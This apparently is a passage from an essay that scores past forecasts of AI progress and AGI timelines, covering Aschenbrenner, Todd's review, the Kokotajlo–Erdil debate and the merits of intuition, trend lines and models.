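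The scorecard left AGI by 2027 open because no AI had yet shown that it could carry out research from start to finish on its own. Thirteen months remain. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, slightly too late for Aschenbrenner's forecast, while Lifland and colleagues expect something at least as capable in 2027. His claim has held up well so far, but "strikingly plausible" commits him to so little that he could defend it even if 2027 passes without AGI. A reader in 2024 might have taken it to mean a probability anywhere from 20% to 60%.

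Aschenbrenner's political forecasts look weaker. He expected the US government to absorb the leading labs into a national project by 2027 or 2028, as *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* describes. By mid-2026, national security agencies were more involved, but there was no such project.

### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked 18 months of predictions by AI researchers, company leaders, the public, himself and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI researchers underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd says a good rule would have been to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

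| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hard math problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
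| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for both benchmarks were higher than most, but still far too low. The largest miss was in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

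AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster rate would last, so he often forecast a rate about halfway between the old and new ones. The faster rate continued, and he blames part of his error on this choice. He also thinks he misread low scores, because a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

*AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts he checked, but it underestimated revenue. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

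Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The record for 2025 alone is also more mixed than his title suggests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey whose respondents expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to reach 88% by the end of the year. It reached 81%, but they underestimated the AI companies' revenue by about half. Underestimation was a bigger problem in 2026. Cotra writes in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that by early March, her January forecast for time horizons already looked too conservative.

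Todd's scoring provides little direct evidence about the forecasts of people who left labs with long timelines. Karpathy's decade, Sutskever's 5 to 20 years and Sutton's 50% by 2040 can't be settled within 18 months. The scoring also mostly covers revenue and tests with checkable answers, while the skeptics' main complaints concern lasting memory, the physical world and messy work. Todd also had an interest in the result, because he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he is critical of his own numbers.

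The skeptics' forecasts are hard to score because none of them wrote down a number for what agents should manage in 2026, though a person who expects employee-like agents in 2035 presumably has some idea. We can only check their remarks about the present, such as Karpathy's comment that agents don't work, which he withdrew within months, and LeCun's predictions about what LLMs would never learn. Those held up badly, so it is fair to trust the long forecasts somewhat less, but someone who was wrong about coding in 2026 could still be right about household robots in 2035.

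### Kokotajlo against Erdil

The debate that Patel hosted on November 27 better shows how far apart careful forecasters now are. Kokotajlo's opponent, Ege Erdil, is a researcher at Google DeepMind, so he is an outside comparison and not someone who left a lab. The two agreed on much more than Patel had expected.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about the chance of a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps speeding up AI research although the supply of chips and human-made data stays roughly fixed. If this feedback loop lasts for many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out, ten years of progress might happen in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence justifies only a 10 to 20% chance of this in the next three years, while Kokotajlo thinks it is more likely than not.

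Kokotajlo's median of 2027 and Erdil's of 2040 make their disagreement look bigger than it is, partly because the medians are for different milestones. Erdil gives about a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that AI will beat every human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives slightly over 50%. Erdil would reach even odds after seeing evidence four times as likely if such AI arrives before 2029 as if it doesn't. Both men said either probability is high enough to require a serious plan.

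Kokotajlo also has a reply to Sutskever. He expects weaknesses such as models' need for huge amounts of data to disappear soon after AI takes over AI research. If so, LLMs could lack an essential idea and still lead to superintelligence quickly, because they would help find the missing idea. This requires current methods to first produce an AI that is good enough at research, which Kapoor and colleagues doubt.

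Even Erdil predicts that AI in 2027 will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Those predictions would have sounded bold a year or two ago. Patel, who interviewed Karpathy, Sutskever and Sutton in late 2025, has also shortened his timeline and now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz.

### What having worked at a lab adds

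Former staff know things that outsiders have to guess, such as how researchers choose experiments and how often a promising result fails to hold on a larger model. Some of this stays useful after they leave, but their knowledge of the latest methods goes out of date. Karpathy, Sutskever, Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo had all left OpenAI by May 2024, four months before it released its first reasoning model.

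Kokotajlo's record is a test of whether inside access improves forecasts. His best-known success is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay that *Introducing AI 2027* describes as a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. He wrote it before he worked at OpenAI, which then limited what he could say in public. His median for AGI moved from 2029 to 2027 around the time he joined, so what he saw there may have influenced his forecast. He kept it at 2027 until early 2025, then moved it to the end of 2030 over the next year. In April 2026 he began to move it earlier as coding agents improved, and he moved it earlier again after METR's report in November. If AGI comes in 2027 or 2028, the forecast he held as an insider will have been more accurate than the one he formed after leaving.

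Erdil's example shows that people with inside access can still have long timelines. The AI Futures Project gives only a little weight to lab researchers who say that automated AI research is near. It reasons that if nobody inside the labs expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must be at least weak evidence for it.

Current information about a lab matters more to a forecast than having once worked there. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees, and its report changed Kokotajlo's forecast more than anything a former colleague said this year. But Anthropic redacted much of METR's best evidence to avoid helping competitors. Current staff can see that evidence, but they also have the most to gain if it sounds impressive, partly because Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public.

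Those who left have financial interests on both sides. SSI and AMI Labs need investors to believe that scaling today's methods won't be enough, while Aschenbrenner's fund gains if markets come to share his expectations. Kokotajlo's stake is more reputational, because he is known for the scenario "AI 2027". The AI Futures Project reports that he testified to a Senate subcommittee in September.

Because people on every side have interests at stake, a better guide to their credibility is whether they have made statements against those interests. Kokotajlo's group spent most of a year publishing later dates than the one it was famous for, and Karpathy reversed his position on coding agents while he was still independent. Both deserve some extra trust for that. LeCun and Sutskever have made no comparable concession about their central claims. This may be because they are right, but conceding would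 also go strongly against their interests.

### Intuition, trend lines and models

Karpathy based his forecast on intuition, so nobody can check step by step how he reached his date. His intuition was much more useful for noticing change. He changed his view of coding agents in December 2025, while the AI Futures Project didn't shorten its forecasts until the following April. Using a tool every day is a fast way to learn what it can do now, but not how long the remaining problems will take to solve.

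Trend lines have the best record over the past 18 months, mainly because the trends continued. They need an endpoint, though, and no one knows which time horizon an Automated Coder requires. In August the AI Futures Project therefore turned to a different measure, the speed-up u that AI gives programmers at the labs. If the extra speed, u − 1, doubles every d months and an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of U, the wait is

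d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)] months.

Kokotajlo's best guesses were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5. These values require a little over four doublings, which take 21 months and end in May 2028. The inputs are very uncertain. METR had measured speed-ups as low as 1.04, which it thought were underestimates, and starting from 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030. Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up at 4, and their answers implied a doubling time of 3.5 months, which together give May 2027. The formula does at least show which quantities people disagree about, and those can be measured.

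A bad guess is harder to notice in a larger forecasting model. Years before her work at METR, Cotra built a detailed model of when transformative AI would arrive. According to Scott Alexander's later review, quoted by a reader discussing *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she was close on spending and the price of computing power, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, that means a 4-fold improvement instead of a 243-fold one, an error large enough to ruin the forecast. She had taken her figure mainly from one paper about an image-recognition task that was already easy. Aschenbrenner's much simpler calculation assumed half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2-fold, which was nearly right.

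Forecasters usually combine a model with their own judgment, and it is hard to tell which did better. In April 2025 the *AI 2027* model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but Lifland distrusted it and predicted 2030. In August 2026 he wrote that 2030 looked more accurate. Three months later he expected a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027. If he is right this time, both dates for the coder were too late, but the model's was closer.
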